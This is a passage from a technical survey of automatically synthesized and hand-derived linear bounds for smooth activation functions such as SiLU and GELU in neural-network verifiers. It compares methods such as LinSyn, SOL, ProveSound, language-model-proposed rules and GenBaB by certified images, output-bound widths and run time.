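over all l, u and x in the box. Paulsen and Wang use IbexOpt, a global optimisation program based on interval arithmetic. It splits the three-dimensional region into pieces, discards those that contain no x between l and u, and computes a guaranteed upper limit on Δ. This limit becomes ε. The formula for Δ contains the learned function g, so the proof covers the model's predictions as well. A badly trained model makes the lines looser but never unsound.

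IbexOpt has to split a lot because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of l and u in the formula as independent. In the box around [−2, 2], for example, the chord's slope lies between 0.461 and 0.539, but interval arithmetic without splitting gives 0.432 to 0.577. Points where a tangent touches the curve require even more splitting. For one interval, there is usually a single such point, but over a whole box these points form a surface, and the pieces must be small all along it. This helps explain why the synthesis takes hours of processor time for each function.

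The chord's slope, (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l), causes a further problem when l and u are nearly equal. The slope stays finite, but interval arithmetic divides by a range that includes zero and so cannot bound it. Paulsen and Wang therefore require intervals to be at least 0.01 wide. A verifier can widen a narrower interval before it applies the rule, since the resulting lines are also sound on the original interval. For SiLU, widening barely loosens the bounds, because the best lines on an interval of width 0.01 around zero are only 0.00000625 apart.

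The limit at ±10 matters more, because Paulsen and Wang use plain interval arithmetic in their experiments for intervals that extend beyond it, which gives constants instead of sloped lines. For SiLU on [−2, 11], the constants are about −0.28 and 11.00 and enclose an area of about 147, while the best pair of lines encloses about 14. One could build the rule for a larger range, but the number of boxes grows with the square of the range. Covering −20 to 20 would take 12,880 boxes instead of 3,240.

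The method works for any differentiable function with a Lipschitz constant if IbexOpt can evaluate it over ranges. Paulsen and Wang applied it to Swish, GELU, Mish, x·tanh(x) and arctan(x)² − x. On most networks, auto_LiRPA certified far more images with the resulting rules than with decomposition.

Such a rule returns one fixed lower line and one fixed upper line for each interval. For SiLU on [−2, 2], every tangent is a sound lower bound, but IbexOpt has proved only the tangent at g(l, u) sound, so the verifier cannot safely move the touching point to improve the output bound. A possible extension is to let the touching point vary within a range during the proof, which would add a fourth variable.

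### Checking rules written as programs

IbexOpt is needed because the activation functions contain exponentials. For functions made of straight or polynomial pieces, an SMT solver can prove a rule exactly, without any shift. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) automate only the proof in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*. A person writes the rule in ConstraintFlow, a small language for describing verifiers, and their tool, ProveSound, tries to prove it sound. In the format of DeepPoly, a widely used verifier, a rule computes four bounds for each neuron: lower and upper numbers, and lower and upper linear expressions in other neurons.

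A verifier has to be sound for every network, and networks differ in size and layout. ProveSound therefore builds a symbolic network containing only the neurons that the rule refers to. For an activation function, these are the input neuron and the output neuron. Their values and bounds are unknowns. If the rule operates on the individual terms of a linear expression, for example by replacing each neuron with that neuron's own bound, ProveSound adds the necessary neurons with unknown coefficients. A proof for the symbolic network holds for every real network that fits the pattern.

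When l < 0 < u, the upper line for ReLU is the chord u(x − l)/(u − l). ProveSound encodes the assumptions that the old bounds are correct, so l ≤ x ≤ u, and that the output is max(x, 0). It then uses Z3, an SMT solver, to search for a case where the output exceeds the chord. For x ≥ 0, multiplying x ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) by u − l and simplifying gives −l·x ≤ −l·u, which holds because −l is positive and x is at most u. For negative x, the output is zero and the chord is at least zero. Z3 finds no counterexample, so the rule is sound for all such l, u and x at once.

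ProveSound took between 2.2 and 5.3 seconds to prove each of the DeepPoly rules for ReLU6, HardTanh, HardSigmoid, HardSwish and the absolute value. Singh and colleagues also inserted random errors into the rules, and for these functions ProveSound found the errors in less than 0.6 seconds.

The proofs have size limits, but these matter mainly for operations with many inputs. The user sets the maximum number of neurons in a layer and the maximum length of linear expressions. Singh and colleagues set both to 10 for pooling layers and to 2,048 for fully connected and convolutional layers. They also tested fully connected and convolutional layers with limits up to 8,192, which corresponds to over 64 million weights in a layer. The number of layers is unlimited. An activation function has one input, so a rule that uses only l, u and x stays well within these limits. Back-substitution loops through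 a step an unknown number of times, so the user has to supply a statement that remains true after each repetition. ProveSound checks this statement before relying on it.

A proof of soundness does not make a rule tight. HardSwish is a cheap approximation of SiLU, equal to x(x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, to 0 below and to x above. For intervals with l < −3 and u ≥ 0, the rule that Singh and colleagues print has the upper line

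HardSwish(u)·(x − l).

This line is u − l times as high as the chord because its formula lacks a division by u − l. It is sound, since u − l is more than 3, but on [−4, 3] it reaches 21 at x = 3, where HardSwish is 3. An SMT solver that checks only soundness would not reject it.

ProveSound cannot verify rules for smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. A user can write these rules in ConstraintFlow, but Z3 cannot check them, and Singh and colleagues note that the problem may be undecidable. They suggest using a δ-complete solver such as dReal in future. The rules' bounds would then need to be loosened slightly, as LinSyn's are.

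### Rules proposed by language models

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) also automates writing the rule. A language model receives a description of the activation function, the grammar of ConstraintFlow and two worked examples, and proposes several rules. A checker looks for errors such as unmatched brackets and undefined names, and a second model repairs them. ProveSound then tries to prove that each rule is sound. If none is, the best one goes back into the prompt with its counterexamples.

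Gu and colleagues compare unsound rules by how far the function lies outside the proposed bounds. One early candidate for HardSigmoid, which rises from 0 at x = −3 to 1 at x = 3 and is flat elsewhere, used the chord as both the upper and the lower line. On [−4, 4], the lower line is 0.125 too high at x = −3. The program computes such errors at sampled points, gives more weight to points where the function is steep, and takes the largest result over all counterexamples, which was 0.0230 for this candidate.

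Gu and colleagues prove that the search ends with a sound rule if each step lowers the cost by at least a fixed amount, which they set to 0.0001. From a cost of 0.0230, that would take at most 230 steps. But the theorem assumes that the language model keeps finding improvements, and nothing guarantees this. In practice, the program stops after a set number of attempts. The cost is also only estimated from samples, so the solver has to prove that the rule is sound.

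GPT-5, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 all found a sound rule for HardSigmoid. GPT-5 did so without using counterexamples and GPT-4o within a few rounds, while the other two needed many more corrections. When Gu and colleagues removed the cost from the feedback to Llama 4 Maverick, most of its rules for a range of functions were well formed but unsound. When they also removed the repair step, many of the rules were not valid programs.

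GPT-5 produced rules for eight activation functions. Five consist of straight or quadratic pieces: ReLU, ReLU6, HardTanh, HardSigmoid and HardSwish. These five are a weaker test of whether GPT-5 can invent rules than they seem. Gu and colleagues chose HardSigmoid because they knew of no sound DeepPoly rule for it, but Singh and colleagues had already proved one. The prompt also lists helper functions that compute the slope and intercept of HardSwish's chord.

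For ReLU and HardTanh, where hand-written rules were available for comparison, GPT-5's rules certified the same fraction of images as the hand-written rules on every network. The fraction for HardSwish was much lower, between 12% and 27%. Some figures are hard to interpret. The main table gives 100% for a HardSigmoid network on handwritten digits with six layers of 500 neurons, but the appendix gives 29% for a network with the same description.

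### The rule for GELU

The other three functions, GELU, ELU and the sigmoid, contain exponentials or the normal distribution. Z3 cannot check rules for these functions, so Gu and colleagues verified the rules and found counterexamples by hand. GPT-5 needed more feedback for these functions than for the piecewise ones.

Its lower line for GELU is 0.5x on every interval. The upper line is 0 if the interval is negative, x if it is positive, and the chord if it contains zero. These lines are sound, and the lower one has the same short proof as it does for SiLU. The rule would also work for SiLU itself, and on [−2, 2] it would return the best possible pair. Elsewhere it can be very loose:

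| Interval | GPT-5's lines for GELU | Area | Smallest possible area |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.9545 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| [−1, 3] | 0.5x and 0.789x + 0.630 | 3.67 | 2.31 |
| [−4, −2] | 0.5x and 0 | 3.00 | 0.04 |
| [4, 6] | 0.5x and x | 5.00 | 0.0001 |

The sigmoid rule is even looser on intervals that contain zero, where it returns the constants 0 and 1 as bounds. On [−2, 2], the area between these bounds is 18 times the smallest possible.

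The rule also returns a lower and an upper number for each neuron, and these are wrong for GELU. Gu and colleagues state that GELU is monotonic and take its values at l and u as the range, but GELU falls to a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then rises. On [−2, 2], the rule gives a lower limit of −0.0455, about 0.12 above the function's minimum. auto_LiRPA's default method would make the same mistake for a custom SiLU operation, and here the mistake passed a manual soundness check.

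The harm depends on the verifier. Back-substitution that always continues to the network's input uses the linear expressions and mostly bypasses the faulty numbers. But Singh and colleagues describe a faster variant that stops two layers back and inserts each neuron's numerical range there. With this GELU rule, that variant could report a false proof.

The certified fractions for GELU are surprisingly high for such loose lines. On a digit classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, the rule certified 94% of the images, and on several larger networks it certified 100%. The perturbations were at most 0.005 per pixel, but with this rule, small perturbations do not tighten the lines much. For a neuron with an input between 4 and 4.1, the two lines are still about 2 apart. One possible explanation is that the numerical ranges helped certify some of the images, in which case a few of the certificates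 could be unsound.

### Rules in program analysis

Researchers in program analysis, who prove properties of ordinary software, have the same problem. They call a bound rule an abstract transformer, and experts have traditionally written one by hand for each type of instruction. *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers* (2021) presents a program that generates such rules as simple code, and reports finding four soundness bugs in the hand-written rules of two existing tools.

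Composing rules also loses precision in this field, as it does for SiLU. *Synthesizing Best Abstract Transformers via Parallel Bit-Vector Optimization* (2026) therefore derives a single rule for a whole sequence of machine instructions. The method works on fixed-width integers, so it does not apply to activation functions on the real numbers.

The method in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber, Banerjee and Singh, 2025; first released as *Universal Synthesis of Differentiably Tunable Numerical Abstract Transformers*) comes closer to what a neural network verifier needs. It produces a family of sound bounds and uses gradient descent to choose a good one, much as α-CROWN tunes its tangent points.

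The family comes from a standard technique in optimisation. Suppose a program needs a lower bound on y − x, given that x ≤ 10, that y is between 1 and 11, and that x − y + 1 ≤ 0. The ranges alone give 1 − 10 = −9. For any λ ≥ 0, we can add λ·(x − y + 1) to y − x. This term is never positive, so the sum is at most y − x, and any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on y − x. With λ = 0.3 the bound is −6, with λ = 0.6 it is −3, and with λ = 1 the variables cancel and the bound is 1, the best possible. Every λ ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the program can stop whenever it runs out of time. In experiments on program analysis, this technique reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

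The method covers linear and quadratic operations with linear conditions, such as each piece of HardSwish. For other functions, including GELU and the sigmoid, it uses an existing library of hand-written rules. Paulsen and Wang's method is therefore the only one of these methods that automatically proves a rule for a smooth activation function.

SiLU's product step, x·s with s = sigmoid(x), is quadratic, so the two approaches can be combined by supplying the sigmoid's lines as linear conditions, but this does not improve the lower line of slope 0.5 on [−2, 2]. The method has to minimise x·s − 0.5x plus multiples of the conditions over all x and s in their ranges. The impossible pairs x = −2, s = 0.8808 and x = 2, s = 0.1192 both give −0.7616 before the conditions are added. Any multiple of a condition that raises the value at one pair lowers it at the other, so the best bound is still 0.5x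 − 0.7616, the same as from decomposition.

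## How much tightness each approach loses

On [−2, 2], the linear bounds that decomposition produces for SiLU enclose twice the smallest possible area, while those from LinSyn and SOL come very close to the minimum. The difference grows in a network because looser bounds in one layer widen the input intervals of the next. On narrow intervals, the gap between even the tightest upper and lower lines grows with the square of the width, so it more than doubles when an interval becomes 1.5 times as wide.

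Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers that Paulsen and Wang trained, with one network for each activation function and dataset. The MNIST networks recognise handwritten digits and have 2,608 neurons in three hidden layers. The CIFAR networks sort small colour photographs into ten classes and have 5,376 neurons in four hidden layers. Each test takes 100 random images and drops those the network misclassifies. The verifier tries to prove that the network still classifies the rest correctly when every pixel changes by up to 8/255 of the brightness range for MNIST, or 1/255 for CIFAR.

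The table gives the certified fractions, with SOL's tolerance set to 10⁻⁵. LiSHT is the function x·tanh(x), and a dash means the method's own paper gives no result.

| Network | Decomposition (auto_LiRPA) | LinSyn | Example-guided rule | SOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SiLU | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| MNIST, GELU | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| MNIST, log-log | 0.00 | 0.24 | – | 0.24 |
| MNIST, Mish | 0.00 | – | 0.28 | – |
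| MNIST, LiSHT | 0.00 | – | 0.11 | – |
| CIFAR, SiLU | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR, GELU | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR, log-log | 0.59 | 0.69 | – | 0.69 |
| CIFAR, Mish | 0.00 | – | 0.29 | – |
| CIFAR, LiSHT | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

The example-guided rule also certified 0.16 (MNIST) and 0.22 (CIFAR) for arctan(x)² − x, which auto_LiRPA could not bound at the time.

The CIFAR fractions are out of fewer images than the MNIST ones. Kern and colleagues list the same results as counts, and SOL's 0.37 for SiLU on CIFAR is 24 images, so the network must have classified only about 65 of the 100 images correctly. The log-log network classified about 39 correctly, so 0.69 is 27 images.

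LinSyn, SOL and the example-guided rule differ by at most three certified images on any network where more than one of them has a result. That difference is too small to rank them, especially as each function has only one network per dataset. Biktairov and Deshmukh also found that extra precision hardly helps. Reducing SOL's tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ narrowed the output bounds by less than 1% and raised the certified fraction on only one network, from 0.23 to 0.24. For SiLU on [−2, 2], even the looser tolerance is 0.03% of the smallest possible area between the bounds.

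### Why decomposition's results vary so much

GELU and SiLU have similar graphs, and LinSyn certifies nearly the same number of MNIST images for each, but decomposition certifies 34 images for SiLU and one for GELU. This is probably because SiLU needs only a sigmoid and a product, whereas the tanh approximation of GELU used in these tests also contains x³. On [−4, 4], the best linear bounds for x³ are 12x − 16 and 12x + 16. At x = 0, the input to the tanh is exactly zero, but these lines only bound it between −0.57 and 0.57. The product step then loses more tightness, as it does for SiLU.

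Decomposition does best on the CIFAR log-log network, where it certifies 23 images, compared with 27 for LinSyn. This may be because the log-log function's slope never exceeds 0.37, which may keep narrow intervals narrow from layer to layer. On MNIST, where the perturbation is eight times larger, decomposition certifies no images for the same function.

### Widths of the output bounds

The certified fraction measures only how often proofs succeed, but the width of the interval that the verifier computes for each output can show that bounds have become tighter even when every proof still fails. Paulsen and Wang report that LinSyn's output intervals are often 2 to 5 times narrower than those from decomposition, and Biktairov and Deshmukh report the same range for SOL.

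For the example-guided rule, Paulsen and Wang give the size of the output set relative to decomposition:

| Function | MNIST | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| GELU | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Mish | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| LiSHT | 0.32 | 0.09 |

They define size as the volume of the box that encloses all ten outputs. If the figures were ratios of volumes, 0.59 would mean that a typical output interval had shrunk by only 5%. Such a small change would probably not raise the number of certified images from 34 to 74, so the figures are more likely ratios of average widths.

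LiSHT on CIFAR has the largest reduction in the table, by a factor of about 11, but neither method certifies any images. This network is an exception to Paulsen and Wang's statement that their approximations "always result in more verification problems solved", which holds for the other seven networks for which they have both results. Kern and colleagues later certified no images on this network either, although an attack failed to find a misclassified input for 56 images.

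### Where the example-guided rule is loose

The example-guided rule loses little tightness on SiLU and GELU but a great deal on some other functions. On MNIST, SLiR, the automatic method of Kern and colleagues, certifies 63 images for Mish, compared with 28 for the example-guided rule, and 81 for LiSHT, compared with 11. SLiR achieves these results before tuning any slopes, and both methods aim for the smallest area, so the example-guided lines must often be far from the minimum.

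Kern and colleagues trace part of the loss to the method's grouping of intervals into boxes. One of their examples, for Mish, is the box with l between −9 and −8 and u between −1 and 0, where a single shift has to make the tangents sound for every interval.

Suppose, for example, that the learned model always returns the midpoint as the touching point. For [−8, −1], this choice gives the smallest possible area, 0.79. But on [−8, 0], the tangent at −4 is 0.29 below Mish at x = 0, so all upper lines in the box must move up by 0.29. This increases the area for [−8, −1] to 2.80. A trained model would find a better compromise, but intervals that end near zero need very different lines from those that end near −1.

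This box has sides of length 1, although Paulsen and Wang say they used 0.25 in all experiments. With smaller boxes, each large shift would affect fewer intervals.

In another example from the same box, the shift is small but the model predicts a poor touching point. Kern and colleagues also point out that the rule does not cover intervals that extend beyond ±10. LiSHT grows in both directions, so networks that use it may produce many such intervals.

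### Comparisons on LSTMs

Paulsen and Wang describe auto_LiRPA's bounds as hand-crafted. Experts did derive the library's rules for elementary operations, but at the time it had no rule for SiLU or GELU as a whole. The large gains in the table are therefore over automatic decomposition, and we cannot infer from them how well an expert's GELU bound would have done.

The LinSyn tests include one comparison with bounds designed for particular functions. POPQORN, a verifier for recurrent networks, computes planes for the two products that occur in a standard LSTM, sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) and x·sigmoid(y). The LSTM in the test classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. The perturbation changes each of the 64 numbers that represent the first word by at most 0.04 and leaves the other words unchanged.

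POPQORN and decomposition each certified 93% of the sentences. LinSyn certified 91% in one of Paulsen and Wang's tables and 90% in another, but in their introduction they describe LinSyn as at least as accurate as POPQORN. POPQORN is also only partly derived by hand, since it finds its planes by gradient descent. Paulsen and Wang call its bounds handcrafted in the LinSyn paper, but in their example-guided paper they list it among the methods that rely on computationally demanding solvers.

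Decomposition does well here because the two factors depend on separate variables, so the product step causes no avoidable loss. The planes that bound the product, known as McCormick envelopes, are the optimal linear relaxation according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). The only avoidable loss comes from the lines that bound the sigmoid and tanh, for which the library has dedicated rules.

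Another LSTM in the LinSyn tests, which uses the log-log function in place of the sigmoid, supports this explanation. The factors still depend on separate variables, but the library must build the bounds for 1 − e^(−e^x) from several operations. On this network, the certified fraction is 0.16 for decomposition and 0.82 for LinSyn. The two LSTMs have different weights, which may account for some of decomposition's drop, but LinSyn's much smaller drop suggests that the loose log-log bounds cause most of it.

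### Comparisons with hand-derived bounds on image classifiers

Kern and colleagues published a more direct test in June 2026. They ran α-CROWN, which by then had a hand-derived rule for GELU, on Paulsen and Wang's networks. They also tested its older rules for the sigmoid and tanh on two MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons. The table gives the number of certified images out of 100, before tuning:

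| Network | α-CROWN's hand-derived lines | SLiR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sigmoid | 27 | 29 |
| MNIST, tanh | 10 | 16 |
| MNIST, GELU | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR, GELU | 11 | 20 |

The automatic lines are better on all four networks, though tuning narrows every gap. On the network in the third row, most of LinSyn's original advantage came from the weak baseline. LinSyn certified 72 images there and decomposition certified one, but the rule an expert derived by hand certifies 64.

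The remaining gap may come from where α-CROWN initially places its tangents, rather than from hand derivation itself. In their work on encrypted networks, Kern and colleagues derived a finer set of cases for GELU by hand. Their rule places the tangent at the midpoint of the interval or, if the midpoint is outside the permitted range, at the nearest permitted point.

For intervals that contain zero, this choice gives the smallest area. The chord is a sound upper line there, and no sound upper line can be lower at the midpoint. For the lower line, let p be the leftmost permitted touching point, where the tangent passes through the left end of the graph, and let q be the rightmost. By SOL's theorem, a sound lower line is optimal if it meets the lower convex hull at the midpoint.

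Between p and q, the hull follows the curve, so if the midpoint is in this range, the tangent at the midpoint touches the hull there. To the left of p, the hull is the straight segment from the left end of the graph to the point of tangency at p. This segment lies on the tangent at p, so that tangent is the best lower line if the midpoint is to the left of p. On [−4, 1], for example, the midpoint is −1.5 and p is about −0.894, so the best lower line is the tangent at p. The same argument applies to the right of q.

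The finer rule and SOL therefore return the same lines on these intervals, to within numerical tolerance. Kern and colleagues did not test the finer rule on Paulsen and Wang's networks, but before tuning, the rule should certify about as many images as SOL, which certified 73.

SiLU still lacks a comparison with a bound derived by hand. α-CROWN certifies 34 images on the MNIST network before tuning, as many as decomposition did in 2022, so it probably still decomposes SiLU. LinSyn and SOL certify 76. An expert could close this gap too with a hand-derived bound, since the argument for GELU's chord and tangents also works for SiLU.

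### The experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would compare the best hand-derived rules with the best automatic ones on the same networks. For GELU, it would include both α-CROWN's current rule and the finer one. For SiLU, someone would first have to write the corresponding rule. The automatic methods would be SOL, whose lines have nearly the smallest area, and SLiR, whose lines the verifier can tune. All methods would have to use the same formula for GELU, because Paulsen and Wang define it by the tanh approximation while Kern and colleagues define it by the normal distribution.

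On some of the existing networks, tighter bounds could certify only a few more images. Kern and colleagues attacked every image by following the network's gradient towards a misclassification. On the MNIST network with SiLU, the attack failed on 86 images, and the automatic methods already certify 76 of them. At most ten more can be certified, and fewer if the attack missed some misclassified inputs. The CIFAR network with GELU is a better test, because the attack failed on 60 images and SOL certifies only 20.

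The MNIST log-log network leaves even more room for improvement, since SOL certifies 24 images and the attack failed on 85. But SOL's lines there are within 0.00001 of the smallest area, so an expert could not improve on them by reducing the area. Any further gain would have to come from choosing lines for the whole network or splitting the intervals.

The test should also use several perturbation sizes and many more than 100 images. It should record the lower bound on each image's margin as well as the number of proofs, because a bound can improve considerably and still stay below zero.

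Finally, the experiment should include branch and bound, which Kern and colleagues left out. Shi and colleagues report that their branch-and-bound method, GenBaB, raised the share of verified cases on a network with the sine function from 4% to 60%. That gain is far larger than the difference between hand-derived and automatic lines on any of the four networks above.

Adding branch and bound to the experiment fairly would require a separate table of split points for each method. GenBaB computes this table before verification by going through a grid of possible intervals and finding, for each one, the split that leaves the smallest total area between the lines on the two halves. If every method used the same table, the splits would favour the lines for which GenBaB had computed them.

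## What the bounds cost, and whether the smallest area is the right goal

LinSyn, SOL and the example-guided rule certify nearly the same number of images on the SiLU and GELU networks, but their run times differ widely. The table gives each method's total time, in seconds, for all the images in a test. The "rerun" columns and the SOL times come from Biktairov and Deshmukh, who reran decomposition and LinSyn alongside SOL. The SOL times shown are for a tolerance of 10⁻³. The other times come from Paulsen and Wang.

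| Network | Decomposition | LinSyn | Example-guided rule | Decomposition (rerun) | LinSyn (rerun) | SOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SiLU | 15 | 796 | 195 | 9 | 410 | 100 |
| MNIST, GELU | 359 | 814 | 289 | 230 | 430 | 100 |
| CIFAR, SiLU | 69 | 1,077 | 300 | 35 | 550 | 150 |
| CIFAR, GELU | 1,217 | 1,163 | 419 | 700 | 580 | 150 |

Decomposition is fast only when the formula is short. The tanh approximation of GELU contains many more operations than SiLU, and the library has to bound each one. On the CIFAR network with GELU, decomposition took longer than LinSyn in both sets of runs and certified no images.

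LinSyn spends most of its time on linear programs and dReal queries. An 814-second MNIST test covers at most 100 images on a network with 2,608 neurons, so LinSyn takes at least 8 seconds per image, or a little over 3 milliseconds per neuron, using up to six threads.

The same LinSyn test took 814 seconds in the paper with the rule's 289-second result and 430 in the paper with SOL's 100-second result, so these two results cannot be compared directly. If SOL slowed down by the same factor on the older machine, it would take about 190 seconds, still less than the rule. Paulsen and Wang caution against comparing the rule's run times with decomposition's, because auto_LiRPA heavily uses parallel computation and their own code does not.

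### When a rule pays for itself

The example-guided rule is faster than LinSyn because most of the work happens before verification. For GELU, dividing up the intervals took 104 seconds of processor time, learning the touching points took 2,113, and the proof with IbexOpt took 45,504, which is 95% of the 47,721-second total. Each step can be split across cores, so eight cores need about 5,965 seconds, or 1.7 hours.

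On the MNIST network with GELU, the rule saves 814 − 289 = 525 seconds per test compared with LinSyn. The proof took 5,965 seconds, and 5,965/525 is about 11.4, so the time saved exceeds the proof time during the twelfth test. For SiLU, the proof took less than half as long, and this happens by the fifth test. These figures are rough, because the two papers describe slightly different processors and the programs use them differently. Better code for the rule would not reduce the number of tests much, since GELU would still need eight even if evaluating the rule took no time.

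With the current code, the rule might never save enough time over SOL to make up for the time spent building it. But one person can build the rule and everyone else can reuse it, so whether it saves time overall depends on the total number of tests that all users run. That number is large for GELU, while for an activation function that only one network uses, SOL takes less time overall.

### Area and the output bound

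All three methods are designed to minimise the area between the line and the function, and SOL already comes closer to the minimum than verification requires. Reducing its tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ barely changes the output bounds but increases the run time on the MNIST network with GELU from 100 to 310 seconds. Larger improvements require lines with different slopes.

An example by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the slopes can matter. Their network has the same hidden layer as the small SiLU network, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, but uses the sigmoid. The goal is to prove that the output is positive. With the smallest-area lines on [−2, 2], the verifier computes an output range of −0.079 to 6.073, so the proof fails. Zhang and colleagues then use the tangents at the two ends of the interval. These lines enclose about six times as much area, but the computed range shrinks to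 0.177 to 5.817, and the proof succeeds.

This happens because the area depends only on the lines' heights at the midpoint, whereas the output bound depends on their heights at the worst input. A linear function on a square is smallest at a corner, and at every corner of this square one hidden neuron's input is −2 or 2. At 2, the smallest-area upper line is 0.935, while the sigmoid is 0.881. The tangent at 2 is exact there. It is much too high at the midpoint, but that matters little if the neuron at the end of its interval has the larger weight.

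In networks without negative weights, the ends of the neurons' intervals always matter most, because every neuron's output rises with every input. Each output score is therefore smallest when all neurons are at the lower ends of their intervals. Zhang and colleagues prove that their choice of lines is the best possible for such networks, and report certified perturbations up to 251% larger than those of earlier tools. Ordinary networks have weights of both signs, and finding the best lines for them is a non-convex optimisation problem that is hard to solve in practice.

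Minimising area is still a reasonable default. Zhang and colleagues compared VeriNet, which minimises area, with DeepCert, which sometimes chooses parallel lines instead, on 20 networks with S-shaped activation functions. VeriNet certified larger perturbations on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, but their results never differed by more than 3%. Choosing a different fixed criterion for each neuron therefore helps little on typical networks. Choosing lines for the particular output that the verifier has to bound helps more.

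### Returning a family of lines

The best lower line for a neuron can depend on which output is being bounded. For example, if a neuron computes SiLU(z) with z in [−2, 2], the best lower line for the output SiLU(z) + 0.5 is horizontal. A second output might also receive z through a connection that skips the activation function, making it SiLU(z) − 0.8z. Its true minimum is about −0.093. The horizontal line gives a lower bound of −1.879, the smallest-area line 0.5z gives −0.6, and only a line of slope 0.8 gives −0.093. A synthesizer given only the function and the interval cannot determine which slope the verifier will need.

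The verifier also cannot adjust the slope of a finished line by itself. If it changes 0.5x to 0.6x, the line rises above SiLU just to the right of zero. Each slope a has its own highest sound intercept,

b(a) = min over x in [l, u] of (SiLU(x) − a·x).

On [−2, 2], this gives:

| Slope a | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept b(a), rounded down | −0.279 | −0.064 | 0 | −0.093 | −0.279 |

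LinSyn, SOL and the example-guided rule each return one point of this function. A verifier that tunes slopes needs the whole function, or a sound lower limit on it that is quick to compute. Calling LinSyn at every step would be too slow, because α-CROWN takes 100 gradient steps by default and repeating the 814-second test that many times would take almost 23 hours.

For the sigmoid, the intercept has a closed formula. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) solves for the points where the sigmoid has slope a, which are x = ±arccosh(1/(2a) − 1). The upper line touches at the positive point, so its intercept is sigmoid(x) − a·x. Before tuning, the program computes the range of slopes for which this line is sound on the neuron's interval. For the upper line on [−2, 2], the range runs from about 0.105, the slope of the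 tangent at x = 2, to about 0.204, the slope of the smallest-area line. After each gradient step, the program moves any slope outside its range back to the nearest limit.

SiLU has no such formula, but a verifier can mix a few proven lines to get a sound approximation. For example, averaging the lines with slopes 0 and 0.5 gives a line with slope 0.25 and an intercept of about −0.139. The best intercept for that slope is −0.064, so the mixed line is somewhat loose. Using more proven lines would make it tighter.

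SLiR's chains of segments and the grid enclosures of Akinwande and colleagues give intercepts closer to the best one. In both methods, the program proves an enclosure of the function once and can then compute a sound intercept for any slope without another proof.

Gomber and colleagues take the same approach in program analysis. Their search can optimize any differentiable objective, so it can directly target the property the user wants to prove.

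### Tuning and splitting on GELU networks

Even the best single pair of lines can be too loose to prove a property. When that happens, GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, splits one neuron's interval [l, u] at a point p and tries to prove the property separately for [l, p] and [p, u]. It discards any part for which the output bound is positive and splits the others again, until no parts remain or time runs out. The time limit in most of their experiments was 300 seconds per image on one GPU.

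The table shows how many of 100 CIFAR images GenBaB verified on GELU networks with different numbers of neurons per layer:

| Network | Fixed lines | Tuned lines | Tuned lines and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 100 | 0 | 44 | 82 |
| 4 × 200 | 0 | 33 | 65 |
| 4 × 500 | 0 | 27 | 39 |

The zeros result from how Shi and colleagues chose the images. They first ran plain bound propagation and removed every image that it could verify, along with every image for which an attack found a misclassified input. Only the hard images remain, so the 44 and the 82 don't measure the share of all images that the method can verify. They show that, on these images, tuning and splitting matter far more than removing the last few percent of area.

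Splitting helps less when the perturbation is large. On the 4 × 100 architecture, it raised the number of verified images from 39 to 65 with perturbations of 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 with perturbations of 8/255.

### Where to split

ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so zero is the obvious split point. For a smooth function, the best split point depends on the interval, and the midpoint can be a poor choice. On [−5, 1], the best pair of lines for SiLU encloses an area of 3.54. Splitting at the midpoint, −2, reduces the total area only to 1.41, because most of the curvature remains in the right-hand part. Splitting near −0.7 reduces it to 0.52.

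GenBaB looks up each split point in a table that it builds once per network, covering intervals between −5 and 5 and trying points in steps of 0.01. During verification, it uses the entry for the nearest interval, or the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. The table for GELU took 82 seconds to compute, compared with 47,721 seconds of processor time for the example-guided rule. The table is much faster to compute because its entries need no proof. The two parts cover the whole interval wherever it is split, so a bad entry can slow verification but cannot cause a false result.

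Choosing the neuron to split is harder because computing the new output bound for every candidate would take too long. During the initial verification, GenBaB saves linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's input. To score a candidate, it replaces the lines that depend on that neuron and inserts the saved bounds, which skips the layers in between.

Shi and colleagues tested both ideas on the 4 × 100 network. An older scoring method with midpoint splits verified 64 images. The new scores raised this to 74, and adding the precomputed split points raised it to 82. On the 4 × 500 network, however, the simplest version and the full method both verified 39 images.

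### What to recompute after a split

When GenBaB splits a neuron, it changes only that neuron's input interval and keeps the old intervals for all others. This is sound because the old intervals still contain every value that can occur. The verifier then needs new bounding lines only for the functions that take the split neuron as input, and it recomputes the output bound.

New lines alone are not enough, because the verifier still minimises over the whole input region. Suppose the output is SiLU(z) with z = x₁ + x₂, and GenBaB is working on the part where z lies between 0 and 2. The line 0.927z − 0.197 is a sound lower bound there, but the input square also contains points with z = −2, where the line falls to −2.051.

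GenBaB therefore adds the term −βz with β ≥ 0, which is never positive in this part. Gomber and colleagues similarly add multiples of a known condition. With β = 0.927, the z terms cancel and the bound becomes −0.197. The verifier tunes β together with the slopes.

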